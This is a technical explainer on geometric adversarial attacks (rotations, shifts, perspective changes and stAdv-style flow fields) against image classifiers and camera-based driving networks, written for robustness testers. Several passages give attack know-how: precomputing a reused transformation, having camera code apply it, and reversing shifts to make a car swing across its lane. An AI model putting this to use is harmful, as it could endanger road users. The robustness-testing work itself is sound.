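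These limits suit classifiers, because a dog is still recognisable when rotated by 20 degrees and shifted slightly, but they are generous for driving. A 10% shift on the 384-pixel frame is 38 pixels. For a camera with a 90-degree field of view, that corresponds to about 11 degrees of heading, or 4 metres sideways at a distance of 20 metres. This is more than the width of a typical lane, so a driving test should not simply copy these limits. Software defaults should not be copied unchecked either. Baidu's tool limits shifts to 5 pixels but tries every angle up to 180 degrees unless the user sets a range.

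### Why gradients fail

Gradients work very well for pixel noise. The attacker can adjust every colour value separately, about 268,000 of them in a colour image 299 pixels square, and the gradient gives the direction in which to change each one. Because the changes are tiny, the gradient stays fairly accurate over the whole permitted range, and the many small gains add up. Engstrom and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which the peaks of the loss were about equally high, so it hardly mattered which one a search reached.

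An attacker who rotates and shifts an image controls only three numbers, the angle and the horizontal and vertical shifts, and each step moves the entire picture. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and the horizontal shift for a few random images and found many low peaks, where a gradient search gets stuck. On MNIST there were fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives almost no direction. They also tested ImageNet classifiers on 50 random images and found that the angles that caused errors did not form one continuous range. A model might fail at 12 degrees, classify the image correctly at 16 and fail again at 22.

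Interpolation adds to the difficulty because the gradient depends only on the four pixels blended at each point. The gradient shows what happens when the picture moves by a fraction of a pixel, but it is a poor guide to what happens when the picture turns by ten degrees.

Part of the ruggedness probably comes from the way networks shrink an image internally. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, point out that many layers compute responses at every position and then keep only some of them, such as every second one. If a detector responds only when a pattern sits exactly at its centre, the network may keep that response in one image and discard it after a one-pixel shift. InceptionResNetV2 shrinks the image by a total factor of about 60 in each direction, so only one shift in 3,600 should leave the final responses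 strictly unchanged. They also attached classifiers to the intermediate layers of such networks and found that one-pixel shifts changed fewer than 5% of the labels from early layers, and that the rate rose with depth.

### Gaps in the grid

Grid search beats the other two methods, but it can miss harmful settings that lie between its points. On the 384 by 160 frame, moving from one grid angle to the next shifts a corner pixel by about 7 pixels, and neighbouring shifts on ImageNet were 12 pixels apart. Since a one-pixel difference in position sometimes changes the label, an accuracy of 31% is an upper limit on the model's accuracy against a perfect search.

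*Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with a black-box search called GeoRobust. The search treats the permitted settings as a box, queries the model at the centre and divides the box into thirds. It then keeps dividing the parts that could still contain the worst setting. It identifies these parts using a limit on how fast the model's output can change. Suppose the model's margin, its score for the correct label minus its highest score for a wrong one, is 0.4 at the centre of a part. If the margin can change by at most 0.3 between the centre and the edge, it never falls below 0.1 there, so no setting in that part can fool the model.

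For ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, GeoRobust found the worst combination of rotation, shift and scaling in a few seconds per image on average. The true limit is hard to compute for a large network, so the tool estimates it from the queries it has made. The search converges on the worst setting if it runs long enough, but a guarantee from a short run is only as reliable as that estimate.

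### The border control

Engstrom and colleagues checked the effect of the borders by repeating the attack with the larger black canvas, which keeps the whole image in view, and by training the classifiers on images padded in the same way. Grid search still reduced accuracy from 92% to 7% on CIFAR10 and from 74% to 15% on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure is lower than the 31% in the main experiment, so missing content cannot be the main explanation for the drop.

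Mirrored borders, tested only on CIFAR10, didn't protect the standard classifier either. Its accuracy under grid search was 5% with mirrored borders and 8% with black ones in the same comparison. Classifiers trained on rotated and shifted images did better when the attack used the same type of border as their training. One trained with black borders kept 60% accuracy against black-bordered attacks but only 41% against mirrored ones, while one trained with mirrored borders kept 54% against mirrored attacks and 41% against black-bordered ones.

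So the borders can change a result by 10 to 20 percentage points, though they do not cause the weakness. Azulay and Weiss found a similar pattern. When they shifted a crop of a larger photograph by one pixel, 6% to 7% of labels changed in three networks from the PyTorch library. When they shrank the photograph, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel, 18% to 20% changed. The smaller size may account for some of that difference, but a test report should still state how the software filled the gaps.

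### Newer architectures

The 2017 results come from old networks. No later study described here repeats the 775-candidate grid on current models, but several have tested smaller movements.

*Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) used crops from a wider image, so no borders appeared. It measured the share of images that kept their label under the worst shift an attacker could choose. With shifts of up to 9 pixels, the share was 70% for ResNet-50, 86% for the large version of ConvNeXt (a modernised convolutional network) and 84% for DINOv2, a transformer that Meta trained on a very large image collection. A large training set alone did not guarantee stability, since open-CLIP, trained on some two billion images, kept only 65% of its labels.

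They also examined the list of numbers a network uses to represent an image, using it to retrieve the most similar picture from 1,300 of the same class. For DINOv2, an attacker using one-pixel shifts could change the retrieved picture for about 38% of images. Retrieval among such similar pictures is very sensitive to small changes, so this does not mean that the shift made the representation useless. The result is still relevant to driving, because a small change in the representation that leaves a label unchanged could still alter the waypoints a driving network outputs.

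Most transformers are sensitive to shifts because they cut the image into fixed square patches, and a shift changes the content of every patch. Michaeli and Soudry let an attacker choose any whole-pixel shift of up to 6 pixels in each direction, with content that left one side reappearing on the opposite side. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 82.0% to 70.9% for XCiT-Small and from 70.4% to 50.9% for the smaller XCiT-Nano. In their test that imitated camera movement with crops, the plain Vision Transformer lost the most accuracy of the standard models they compared. A redesign that removes the sampling problem almost eliminated the loss from wrap-around shifts, but it made training the larger model take about seven times as long.

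Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, show similar instability even without a search for the worst case. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) tested 30-degree rotations on an enlarged canvas and, separately, sideways shifts of up to 16 pixels. At least one rotation changed the answer for 15% of images with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 16% with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Shifts changed it for 19% and 17%, respectively. Some questions were about direction, such as whether a squirrel is climbing up, so a changed answer after a rotation was not always an error.

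Both of those models are now dated, but *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) reports that shifts and rotations each changed an answer for about 17% of images with Qwen3-VL-2B, a newer but small model. Shifts turned 694 correct answers into wrong ones and 618 wrong answers into correct ones, so the count of changed answers greatly overstates the loss of accuracy. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) reports that even leading vision-language models do badly at recognising transformed sparse images, such as handwritten digits and sketches, and that rotation is the hardest case.

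Studies disagree on whether larger models are more robust. Wang and colleagues compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that robustness to geometric transformations rose with the number of parameters, and that adding layers helped more than widening them. Wani and colleagues found no such benefit among vision-language models. The two groups used different kinds of models and measures, so both may be right. Small movements still cause errors in networks much newer than those of 2017, though the strongest classifiers lose far less accuracy than the early ones did.

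### Scaling, shear and perspective

Rotation and shift are the smallest useful family of transformations. Scaling multiplies both coordinates by a factor s and can be produced by a lens in front of the camera. Shear moves each row sideways in proportion to its height, with u′ = u + kv, so upright lamp posts lean. Together, rotation, shift, scaling and shear make up the affine transformations, which have six parameters and keep parallel lines parallel.

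Even for rotations and shifts, the same name can refer to different formulas. Wang and colleagues' published matrix for rotation with scaling multiplies the cosines by the scale factor but not the sines, so a nominal factor of 1.2 and a nominal angle of 30 degrees produce an actual factor of 1.15 and an actual angle of 25.7 degrees. Reproducing their attack space requires their matrix as well as their parameter ranges.

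A perspective change can make parallel lines converge. It takes a 3 by 3 matrix, which acts on the position with a 1 added as a third coordinate:

```
( p )   ( a  b  c ) ( u )
( q ) = ( d  e  f ) ( v )
( w )   ( g  h  1 ) ( 1 )
```

The new position is u′ = p/w and v′ = q/w. If g and h are zero, w is always 1 and the transformation is affine. Suppose instead that g is 0.001 and the rest of the matrix matches the identity matrix. The point (100, −40) then has w = 1.1 and moves to (90.9, −36.4), while (−100, −40) has w = 0.9 and moves to (−111.1, −44.4). The right side of the picture shrinks and the left side grows, as when someone looks at a poster from an angle.

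This matrix reproduces exactly how the image changes when a camera turns without moving from its position. For the 90-degree camera and a turn of 5 degrees to the left, the rows are (1, 0, 16.8), (0, 1.004, 0) and (−0.00046, 0, 1). A point in the middle of the frame moves 17 pixels to the right, while points 150 pixels to the left and right of the middle move 25 and 29 pixels. A tester who has only recorded frames can therefore imitate a knocked mount or a light-bending film more closely with this matrix than with a uniform shift.

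In *Beyond Lp Norms*, Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang attacked ImageNet classifiers with 24 kinds of image change, eight of them geometric, and kept the worst of 50 random settings for each. Affine and perspective changes generally did more harm than the other geometric ones. This comparison depends on the range they allowed for each kind, because there is no common scale for comparing the size of a shear with that of a rotation. They, too, had very limited success with gradients, and their plot of the loss for a perspective change is just as rugged.

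Grid search quickly becomes impractical for these larger families. Trying five values for scaling would raise the 775 candidates to 3,875, and trying five values for each of the eight numbers in the perspective matrix would give 390,625. Random sampling avoids this growth because the attacker decides how many settings to try, but a fixed number of samples covers a larger space more thinly.

### The cost of a search while driving

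If the driving network takes 5 milliseconds to process one image, the 775 queries of the full grid take 3.9 seconds. In that time, a camera running at 20 frames a second delivers about 77 more frames, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 54 metres. The attacker can fit ten queries into the 50 milliseconds between frames, which is enough for worst-of-10 but leaves no time for the driving network to process the chosen frame.

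The calculation assumes that the queries run one after another. Wang and colleagues note that a graphics processor can handle a batch of images in little more time than a single image. If a batch of 100 took no longer than one image, eight batches would finish the grid in 40 milliseconds. That estimate is optimistic for a car's computer, which is already running the driving software.

An attacker on the road also does not know the correct answer y in the formula. The best available substitute is the network's output for the unaltered frame, which requires one more query. The attacker then searches for the transformation that changes this output most, whether or not the change is dangerous.

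A tester can pause a simulator during each search, so search time limits only the size of the experiment. One minute of driving at 20 frames a second has 1,200 frames, and searching a full grid on all of them takes about 78 minutes. This gives the attacker more time than almost any real attacker would have, so if the car still drives well, the test is stronger evidence of robustness to this particular search than a real-time test would be.

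### Reusing one transformation

An attacker can avoid the time limit by searching for a transformation beforehand and applying it to every frame, as a film or a bent bracket does anyway.

Results from Engstrom and colleagues give rough bounds on how far a single transformation, reused on every image, could lower a classifier's accuracy. One random transformation per image lowered ImageNet accuracy from 76% to 63%. That result is in effect an average over the whole attack space, so at least one fixed transformation must lower accuracy to about 63% or below. Choosing the best candidate on a grid for each image lowered accuracy to 31%, so no single candidate on that grid can lower it further. For CIFAR10 the bounds are 61% and 3%, a much wider range.

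Azulay and Weiss provide the closest direct evidence. They shifted each image by one pixel in a fixed direction, without any search. This changed nearly 30% of the labels in the worst combination of network and border, and between 5% and 14% with ordinary crops.

An attacker can choose a transformation for reuse by recording frames from similar drives and picking the candidate with the highest average loss across them. With 500 frames, the full grid needs 387,500 queries, or about 32 minutes at 5 milliseconds each. The chosen transformation then needs testing on separate frames, because a fixed rotation, like the scratched lenses, may lose much of its effect on new scenes.

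A fixed transformation could be a stronger attack on a moving car than one chosen separately for each frame, because a constant shift pushes the planned path in the same direction every time. A separate search on each frame may shift one frame left and the next right, and the resulting steering errors would partly cancel before the car had moved far.

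## Bending the image locally with a flow field

A flow field has two settings for every pixel, a horizontal and a vertical displacement, so the 384 by 160 frame has 122,880 settings, compared with three for a rotation and shift. That is far too many for a grid search, but gradient-based optimization works well, as it does for pixel noise. Xiao and colleagues named their version of the attack stAdv, for "spatially transformed adversarial examples".

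### How stAdv computes the field

The flow field gives each pixel (u, v) of the altered image a displacement (Δu, Δv). The pixel takes its colour from the point (u + Δu, v + Δv) in the original image, with bilinear interpolation if that point lies between pixels. The displacement points to the source of the colour, so the content moves the opposite way. If every Δu is +1, the picture shifts one pixel to the left.

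A small displacement changes a pixel only where neighbouring colours differ. Suppose an asphalt pixel with a brightness of 0.3 lies just to the left of a lane line with a brightness of 0.9. With Δu = 0.25, the pixel takes three quarters of its colour from the asphalt and one quarter from the line, which gives 0.45. Xiao and colleagues accordingly found the largest displacements near the edges of objects.

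To find the field f for an image x, the attack minimises a sum of two terms:

minimise L_adv(x, f) + τ L_flow(f) over f

The first term rewards the wrong output. If the attacker wants the label t, it is

L_adv = max( max over i ≠ t of g(x′)ᵢ − g(x′)ₜ , κ )

where x′ is the altered image and g(x′)ᵢ is the network's score for label i. The number κ sets how decisively the wrong label must win, and Xiao and colleagues set it to 0. If a sign classifier gives "stop" a score of 7 and the attacker's chosen label a score of 4, this term is 3. Once the chosen label has the highest score, the term stays at 0 and only the second term can still fall.

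The second term is the smoothness penalty, which adds up the differences between neighbouring displacements:

L_flow(f) = Σₚ Σ_q∈N(p) √( (Δuₚ − Δu_q)² + (Δvₚ − Δv_q)² )

Here p runs over all pixels and N(p) is the set of pixels next to p. The weight τ, which was 0.05 in the main experiments, sets how much smoothness matters relative to producing the wrong output. Both terms have gradients with respect to every displacement, so a standard optimiser can minimise their sum. Xiao and colleagues used L-BFGS, which uses recent gradients to estimate how the slope is changing and chooses its steps accordingly.

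### What the smoothness penalty allows

The two flow fields below each cover a patch of nine pixels, where a pixel's neighbours are only those directly above, below, left and right of it. In the first field, the centre pixel has a horizontal displacement of 1 and the others have none. In the second, all nine pixels have a horizontal displacement of 1.

```
0 0 0      1 1 1
0 1 0      1 1 1
0 0 0      1 1 1
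```

In the first field, the centre differs by 1 from each of its four neighbours. The sum counts each pair twice, once from each side, so the penalty is 8. In the second field, all the differences are zero, so the penalty is zero. It would still be zero if all nine displacements were 10, but a displacement of 10 at the centre alone would give a penalty of 80.

The penalty is therefore zero for a uniform shift of the whole image, however large, but not for any other rigid transformation. On the 384 by 160 frame, moving a block of lane marking 10 pixels wide and 40 high by one pixel gives a penalty of 200, because only neighboring pixels on opposite sides of its outline move differently. Moving 400 scattered pixels by the same amount gives 3,200. Rotating the whole frame by one degree gives about 4,270, since every pixel moves slightly differently from the next.

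The smoothness penalty can be the same for an abrupt change in displacement as for a gradual one. If the displacement jumps from 0 to 1 between two columns, each row adds 2 to the penalty. If it rises in ten steps of 0.1, each row still adds 2, even though the image has no visible break.

### Success rates on classifiers

Xiao and colleagues ran targeted white-box attacks on three networks for MNIST digits and two for CIFAR-10 photographs. The attack succeeded on 99.95% to 100% of images against the MNIST networks, which were about 99% accurate. Against the CIFAR-10 networks, which were 93.2% and 95.8% accurate, it succeeded on 99.6% and 98.8% of images, respectively. For ImageNet, the paper gives examples but no success rate. In one example, three different flow fields make a network label a mountain bike as a goldfish, a Maltese dog or a tabby cat, and nearly 90% of the displacement falls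 on the bike.

These rates are much higher than those of the rotation-and-shift attack, and the attacker could also choose which wrong label the network would output. But the attacker needed the network's gradients and had to run a separate optimisation for every image.

### Later variants

Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2018), in *ADef*, replaced the single optimisation with a series of small deformations. At each step, the attack calculates how strongly a displacement at each pixel would change the gap between the correct label's score and a wrong one's. If Dᵢ is that sensitivity at pixel i, the smallest field that should close the gap is

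displacement at pixel i = gap × Dᵢ / Σⱼ |Dⱼ|²

If the gap is 2 and the image has only two pixels, with sensitivities of 3 and 1, the displacements are 0.6 and 0.2, which closes the gap (3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.2 = 2). Real networks do not respond this simply, so the attack smooths the field, applies it and repeats the calculation until the label changes. On ImageNet, this took an average of about four rounds per image. The attack succeeded on 98.9% of the images that Inception-v3 had classified correctly and 99.8% of those that ResNet-101 had classified correctly. In a typical success, the largest displacement was about 0.6 pixels.

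Aydin, Sen and colleagues (2021), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift*, displaced only the colour information and left every pixel's brightness unchanged. People see errors in colour less clearly than errors in brightness, so the attack needs no smoothness penalty. After removing images with little colour, about 15% of the CIFAR-10 test set, they fooled a CIFAR-10 network on 98.1% of the remaining images, compared with 97.3% for stAdv. Road scenes are mostly grey asphalt and, at night, mostly dark, so this variant would probably have less colour to shift.

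*SSTA* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) bends only the salient region, the part of the image that a separate network picks out as the main object. The attack succeeded on 99.9% to 100% of images for five ImageNet classifiers, two of them transformers. A street scene has no single main object, but a tester could similarly confine the bending to a sign or a lane marking.

These three variants need gradients. The black-box version in *STBA* (2024), by Liu, Lam and colleagues, needs only the network's output scores. It separates the image into a blurred copy and the remaining fine detail, and displaces only the detail. To find a harmful flow field, it tries a random batch, compares the resulting scores, and moves the centre of the next batch towards the more harmful ones. With at most 1,000 queries per image, it fooled normally trained networks on 96% to 100% of images. For networks trained to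 resist pixel noise, the range was 45% to 96% with 1,000 queries and 93% to 100% with 10,000. Rival attacks did much worse on most of the resistant networks, but several of them could change each pixel value by at most 0.05, and those networks had been trained to resist small changes of that kind.

### Whether people notice

Xiao and colleagues showed 93 online workers an original image beside its altered version for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. Across 2,740 judgements, the workers picked the altered image 47% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

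Two later studies gave people a harder task and more time. Aydin and colleagues used ten source images and asked participants, with no time limit, whether the second image in a pair was the same as the first or slightly distorted. Participants called stAdv images the same in 51% of cases, compared with 87% for identical pairs and 78% for the colour-only attack. In the SSTA study, Liu and colleagues allowed 100 seconds per image and let people zoom in, and participants identified more than 90% of the stAdv images as altered. Both groups were promoting a rival method, but their results are compatible with the first study, since the bent images look realistic at a glance and many of them look different from the original under close comparison.

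Flow-field distortion is hard to hide in street scenes. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2020), in *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations*, observed that distortion becomes noticeable when it turns straight lines into curves, and driving frames are full of straight lines such as kerbs, poles and lane markings. The visible bending matters only if someone looks at the frames or software checks them for bent lines.

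### Networks trained on pixel noise

Xiao and colleagues tested stAdv on networks defended by three kinds of adversarial training against pixel noise. It succeeded on 28% to 50% of MNIST images and 30% to 49% of CIFAR-10 images. Two pixel-noise attacks did worse, succeeding on at most 9% of MNIST images and 23% of CIFAR-10 images. The training cut stAdv's success rate by half or more. The paper does not make clear whether they recomputed the flow fields for each defended network, which would normally make the attack stronger.

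Aydin and colleagues found the opposite ranking with their own implementation of stAdv. On three adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks, stAdv succeeded on 30%, 27% and 74% of images, while the Carlini and Wagner attack, one of the two noise attacks in the earlier comparison, succeeded on 66%, 68% and 91%. Alaifari and colleagues also found noise training effective. On two MNIST networks, it reduced ADef's success rate from over 99% to 7% and 20%. Training on ADef's deformations was less effective, leaving success rates of 54% and 45%.

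Noise training thus gives some protection against local bending, though the amount varies widely between studies. It does not help against rotations and shifts. A plausible reason for the difference is that a half-pixel displacement mainly changes brightness along edges, which resembles noise more than a ten-pixel shift does. Testers should not infer a network's resistance to one kind of movement from its resistance to the other.

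Blurring the image by averaging each pixel with its eight neighbours restored the correct label for 45% to 80% of stAdv images. But when Xiao and colleagues included the blur in the attack's calculation, the success rate returned to nearly 100%.

### The problem of a moving scene

A flow field fits only one frame, because objects move in the image as the car drives. Suppose a car with a 90-degree camera running at 20 frames a second travels at 50 kilometres an hour, and a sign stands 3 metres to the side of its path. When the sign is 20 metres ahead, it moves about one pixel outwards by the next frame. At 10 metres, it moves about four pixels. Both movements are larger than the displacements that fooled the ImageNet classifiers, so the field no longer lines up with the sign's edges.

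The attacker would have to compute a new field for each frame. If a forward and a backward pass through the network together take 15 milliseconds, ADef's four rounds take about 60 milliseconds, slightly longer than the 50 milliseconds between frames. The 1,000 optimisation steps that Aydin and colleagues allowed would take 15 seconds, and 1,000 black-box queries at 5 milliseconds each would take 5 seconds.

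A universal flow field, computed in advance for all images, would avoid this. Zhang and colleagues trained a network to produce one such field and one pattern of pixel noise. On four ImageNet classifiers, the noise alone changed 91% to 97% of labels, and adding the flow field raised this to between 98% and 99%. The field alone was weaker, and the gain of 1 to 7 percentage points does not show how well it would work without noise. Still, the result means an attacker does not always need a new field for every frame. Code in a camera could store such a field and apply it without running the driving network.

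The attack has no obvious physical equivalent. Films, lenses and knocked camera mounts move large parts of the picture together, whereas a computed field changes direction along the edges of particular objects. Uneven glass would bend the picture more gradually, which is less effective. When Alaifari and colleagues smoothed their fields more heavily, the attack's success rate on Inception-v3 fell from 99% to 68%, although they note that their 3-pixel limit may be too strict for smooth fields.

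### Applications to driving

Few studies have applied flow fields to driving tasks. *Potential Auto-driving Threat* (2022) uses a universal flow field against networks that remove rain from camera images. Rain removal comes before perception, so damage to the cleaned image would affect the car only through the driving network. *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2023) collects attacks that include stickers, logos, shadows and pixel noise, several of which someone could apply to a real sign.

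Two recent papers use similar terms for different attacks. *A Unified Spatial Alignment Framework for Highly Transferable Transformation-Based Attacks* (2026) covers street-scene segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel, but its method moves pixels only while computing a pattern of noise. The paper warns that large movements misalign the image with its label map, so a tester who bends a street image must decide whether to bend the correct labels too. Scoring against bent labels tests whether the network's output matches the altered image, while scoring against the original labels tests whether it still matches the actual street. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) attacks driving agents, but its "flow field" is part of an image-generating model and contains no pixel displacements.

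None of these studies gives a success rate for a flow field against lane detection, depth estimation or steering. The method would be easy to adapt, because a tester could replace L_adv with any quantity that has a gradient, such as how far the planned waypoints move towards the oncoming lane.

### Choosing between local and whole-frame attacks

| | Rotation and shift | Flow field |
|---|---|---|
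| Numbers to choose for a 384 by 160 frame | 3 | 122,880 |
| Search that works | Grid or random tries | Gradients, or about 1,000 queries or more |
| Movement in ImageNet tests | Up to 30 degrees and 24 pixels | About 0.6 pixels at most in a typical ADef success |
| Correctly classified ImageNet images fooled | About 59% | About 99% |
| Reuse on later frames | Simple | Needs a universal field |
| Optical equivalent | Film or knocked mount | None obvious |

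A rigid transformation is the better first test for most driving systems because it needs no access to the model and represents faults and optical attacks that could happen on a real car. A flow field is worth the extra work when the threat model includes code that can alter frames and an attacker who can study the network beforehand. It also suits tests of a single component, such as a sign classifier, and tests of a monitor meant to detect displaced cameras, because a local bend can leave the horizon and most of the road in place.

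A driving network's waypoints should follow the lanes, and the smoothness penalty is zero for a uniform shift, so the optimiser may produce little more than a sideways shift with some ripples. The tester should check for this by finding the rotation and shift that best match the flow field and applying them alone. If the car goes equally wrong, the bending added nothing to the attack. As with scratches and rotations, the tester should also run a random flow field with the same smoothness penalty and the same largest displacement.

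## From moved pixels to a wrong steering decision

Since waypoints and steering angles change slightly under almost any transformation, a tester has to decide how much change counts as a failure.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

A test report should answer three questions separately:

- Did the output change?
- Did it change more than the transformation warrants?
- Did it become unsafe?

The usual rule for continuous outputs answers only whether the output changed. Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *UniAda*, count an attack on a steering network as successful if

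|f(x′) − f(x)| > δ

where f(x) is the output for the original image, f(x′) is the output for the altered one and δ is a threshold that the tester sets in advance. Their attack uses pixel noise, but the rule works for any alteration. In their headline result, the steering error exceeded 3.5 degrees on 96.3% of images.

Whether 3.5 degrees matters depends on where the angle is measured and how long the car holds it. A car with a 2.7-metre wheelbase that holds its front wheels at 3.5 degrees for 20 metres ends up about 4.5 metres to one side. If the steering wheel turns by 3.5 degrees instead, and the front wheels by a fifteenth of that, the car moves only 0.3 metres sideways over the same distance.

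To find out whether the change was warranted, the tester needs T′, the change in the output that matches the transformation T. The excess is then

excess change = ‖f(T(x)) − T′(f(x))‖

T′ is easy to state for a network that predicts waypoints as positions in the image, like the one that Piazzesi and colleagues attacked. If the picture shifts by ten pixels, the waypoints should too. A network that outputs only a steering angle has no such simple rule, but the tester can render the scene from a turned camera and work out the appropriate steering for that view.

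The attack changes the image but not the street, so the tester has to judge the planned path against the real street. With recorded images, the tester can check whether the path crosses a lane line, leaves the road or runs into a recorded vehicle. A driving simulator also lets the tester measure collisions and route completion. The path planned from the unaltered image has to pass the same check, because otherwise the attack may not have caused the failure.

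The table applies these criteria to one waypoint, 20 metres ahead in the middle of the lane, when the car has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. The cases are invented, but the distances follow from the geometry in the next part.

| Picture shifts by | Waypoint moves by | Excess change | Sideways error at 20 m | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pixels | 5 pixels | 0 | 0.52 m | Yes |
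| 10 pixels | 10 pixels | 0 | 1.04 m | No |
| 2 pixels | 7 pixels | 5 pixels | 0.73 m | Yes |
| 2 pixels | 15 pixels | 13 pixels | 1.56 m | No |
| 10 pixels | 0 pixels | 10 pixels | 0 m | Yes |

When a ten-pixel shift moves the waypoint by ten pixels, the attack succeeds even though the network has no defect. Training the network to keep its waypoints still would make it worse at following real bends. A network whose waypoint moves seven pixels after a two-pixel shift does have a defect, even though the car stays in its lane. If the waypoint doesn't move at all, the network may be ignoring the image rather than being robust.

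### From pixels to metres

The calculations here use a camera 384 pixels wide with an assumed horizontal view of 90 degrees. Its focal length, measured in pixels, is f = 192 / tan 45° = 192. A point Z metres ahead and X metres to the side appears fX/Z pixels from the middle of the picture. If an attacker shifts the picture sideways by Δu pixels, then

false angle = arctan(Δu / f)

sideways error = Z × Δu / f

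A ten-pixel shift therefore looks like a turn of 2.98 degrees. It misplaces a point by 0.26 metres at a distance of 5 metres ahead, 1.04 metres at 20 metres and 2.6 metres at 50 metres.

Vertical shifts change apparent distances instead. With the camera level and 1.4 metres above a flat road, a road point Z metres ahead appears 192 × 1.4 / Z pixels below the horizon, which is 13.4 pixels for a point at 20 metres. If the attacker raises the picture by 3 pixels, the point appears only 10.4 pixels below the expected horizon, where a point 25.7 metres away should be. If the attacker lowers the picture by 3 pixels, the point appears to be 16.4 metres away.

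This error grows quickly with distance. With the picture raised by 3 pixels, a road point 50 metres away appears to be 113 metres away, one at 10 metres appears to be at 11.3, and one at 5 metres at 5.3. A car approaching a stopped vehicle would therefore tend to brake late, but its distance estimate would improve as it got closer. The same shift also stretches widths, so a 3.5-metre lane would look about 4.5 metres wide at 20 metres.

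Rotation has a surprisingly small effect on the path. Suppose the picture rotates about its centre and the horizon passes through that centre. A distant road point lies close to the centre and moves by few pixels, but each pixel represents more metres at that distance. The two effects cancel, and every road point straight ahead moves sideways by the same amount:

sideways error = camera height × tan(rotation angle)

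This gives 0.12 metres for a 5-degree rotation and 0.81 metres for a 30-degree one. Rotation moves the left and right lane lines by different amounts, so a car that steers midway between them would settle about 0.3 metres off centre after a 5-degree rotation. Rotation harmed the image classifiers tested by Engstrom and colleagues more than shifting did, but by this geometry a shift would do more harm to a car that follows lanes. That holds only while the network still recognises the road. A network trained only on images with level horizons may react to a tilted one in ways the geometry does not predict.

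All these figures are for software that converts image positions to road positions as if the road were flat and the camera had not moved. A network that estimates distance from other cues, such as the size of familiar objects, may err less after a vertical shift.

### What feedback does

Suppose code in the camera shifts every frame ten pixels to the right, and the car starts in the middle of a straight lane. The lane appears 3 degrees to the right, so the car steers right. If it held that false heading, it would drift another 1.04 metres for every 20 metres it travelled. But as the car moves right, the true middle of the lane moves left in the picture, and eventually this cancels the shift. A car that steers towards a point L metres ahead then drives parallel to the lane at

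sideways offset = L × tan(false angle)

The offset is 1.04 metres for L = 20 and 0.26 metres for L = 5. A car 1.8 metres wide in a lane 3.5 metres wide has a margin of (3.5 − 1.8) / 2 = 0.85 metres on each side, so it ends up 19 centimetres over the line if its controller aims 20 metres ahead, but stays 59 centimetres inside it if the controller aims 5 metres ahead. The constant shift needed to reach the line is just over 8 pixels for L = 20 and about 33 pixels for L = 5. Two agents with the same network can therefore give opposite results in the same test because their controllers aim at different distances.

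The calculation makes several assumptions:

- The road is straight and the speed is constant.
- The camera sits on the car's centre line and points straight ahead.
- The waypoints move exactly as far as the picture does.
- The controller steers accurately towards the chosen point.
- No map, laser scanner or second camera contradicts the shifted picture.

The car also takes time to drift, so an attack that lasts only a few frames would barely move it. Suppose the controller uses pure pursuit, which always steers along the circular arc that leads to the target point, and the angles are small. With L = 20, the car reaches the lane line after about 33 metres, or 2.3 seconds at 50 kilometres an hour. It overshoots slightly, to 1.09 metres, before it settles.

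Feedback sometimes amplifies small errors. In *VLG-Drive*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reran their planner in a closed-loop simulator without any attack. Tiny differences in the graphics processor's arithmetic changed the first plan by a few centimetres, and the loop then amplified the difference. On the same type of processor, the percentage score for a single drive had a standard deviation of 12 points. The average over 54 scenarios changed by only 0.4 points. A tester who compares one attacked drive with one baseline run could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the attack.

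### Shifts that change during the drive

Under a constant shift, the car stops drifting once its offset cancels the false angle. An attacker whose code can follow the car's movement could increase the shift as the car drifts, so that the lane always appears 3 degrees to the right and the car keeps turning. Under the same pure-pursuit assumptions, the car is 1.04 metres off after 20 metres of driving and about 4.2 metres off after 40. The shift has to grow from 10 pixels at the start to about 40 at 20 metres and about 90 at 40 metres. If the attack space caps shifts at 10% of the frame's width, or 38 pixels, the attacker can't increase the shift any further after roughly 20 metres.

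Reversing the shift can do more harm than keeping it constant. Once the car has settled 1.04 metres to the right, a switch to ten pixels left moves its target to 1.04 metres left of the lane's middle. The controller now has 2.08 metres to correct and steers about twice as hard as at the start. If it overshoots each correction by a third, and the attacker reverses the shift every time the car reaches its farthest point, the swings grow to twice the constant offset on each side, which is 2.08 metres for L = 20 and 0.52 metres for L = 5.

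The effect of a pixel shift on the car's path depends heavily on how long the shift stays in one direction. With L = 20, at 20 frames a second and 50 kilometres an hour, a ten-pixel shift that alternates between left and right on every frame would never move the idealised car more than about 1.2 centimetres off course. A search that picks the most harmful transformation for each frame, without regard to direction, may move it almost as little. A driving test should therefore include a constant shift and a slowly alternating one alongside any frame-by-frame search.

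### DeepTest and the steering rule

*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) tested three steering networks on shifted and rotated versions of recorded images, five years before Piazzesi and colleagues attacked a driving agent in simulation. The networks, Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, predict only a steering angle. They had come second, third and sixth in a public competition run by the online school Udacity.

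The simple transformations were shifts, rotations, scaling, shear, blur, and changes in brightness and contrast. The shifts were 10 to 100 pixels along both axes at once, so the separate effects of sideways and vertical shifts cannot be determined from the results. The rotations were 3 to 30 degrees. Tian and colleagues also added artificial rain and fog, and they combined transformations to find images that activate as many different internal units of the network as possible, whereas an attacker would search for the largest error.

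They had no correct steering angle for an altered image, so they assumed that it should stay close to the human driver's angle for the original. An output passes if

(human angle − angle for the altered image)² ≤ λ × MSE

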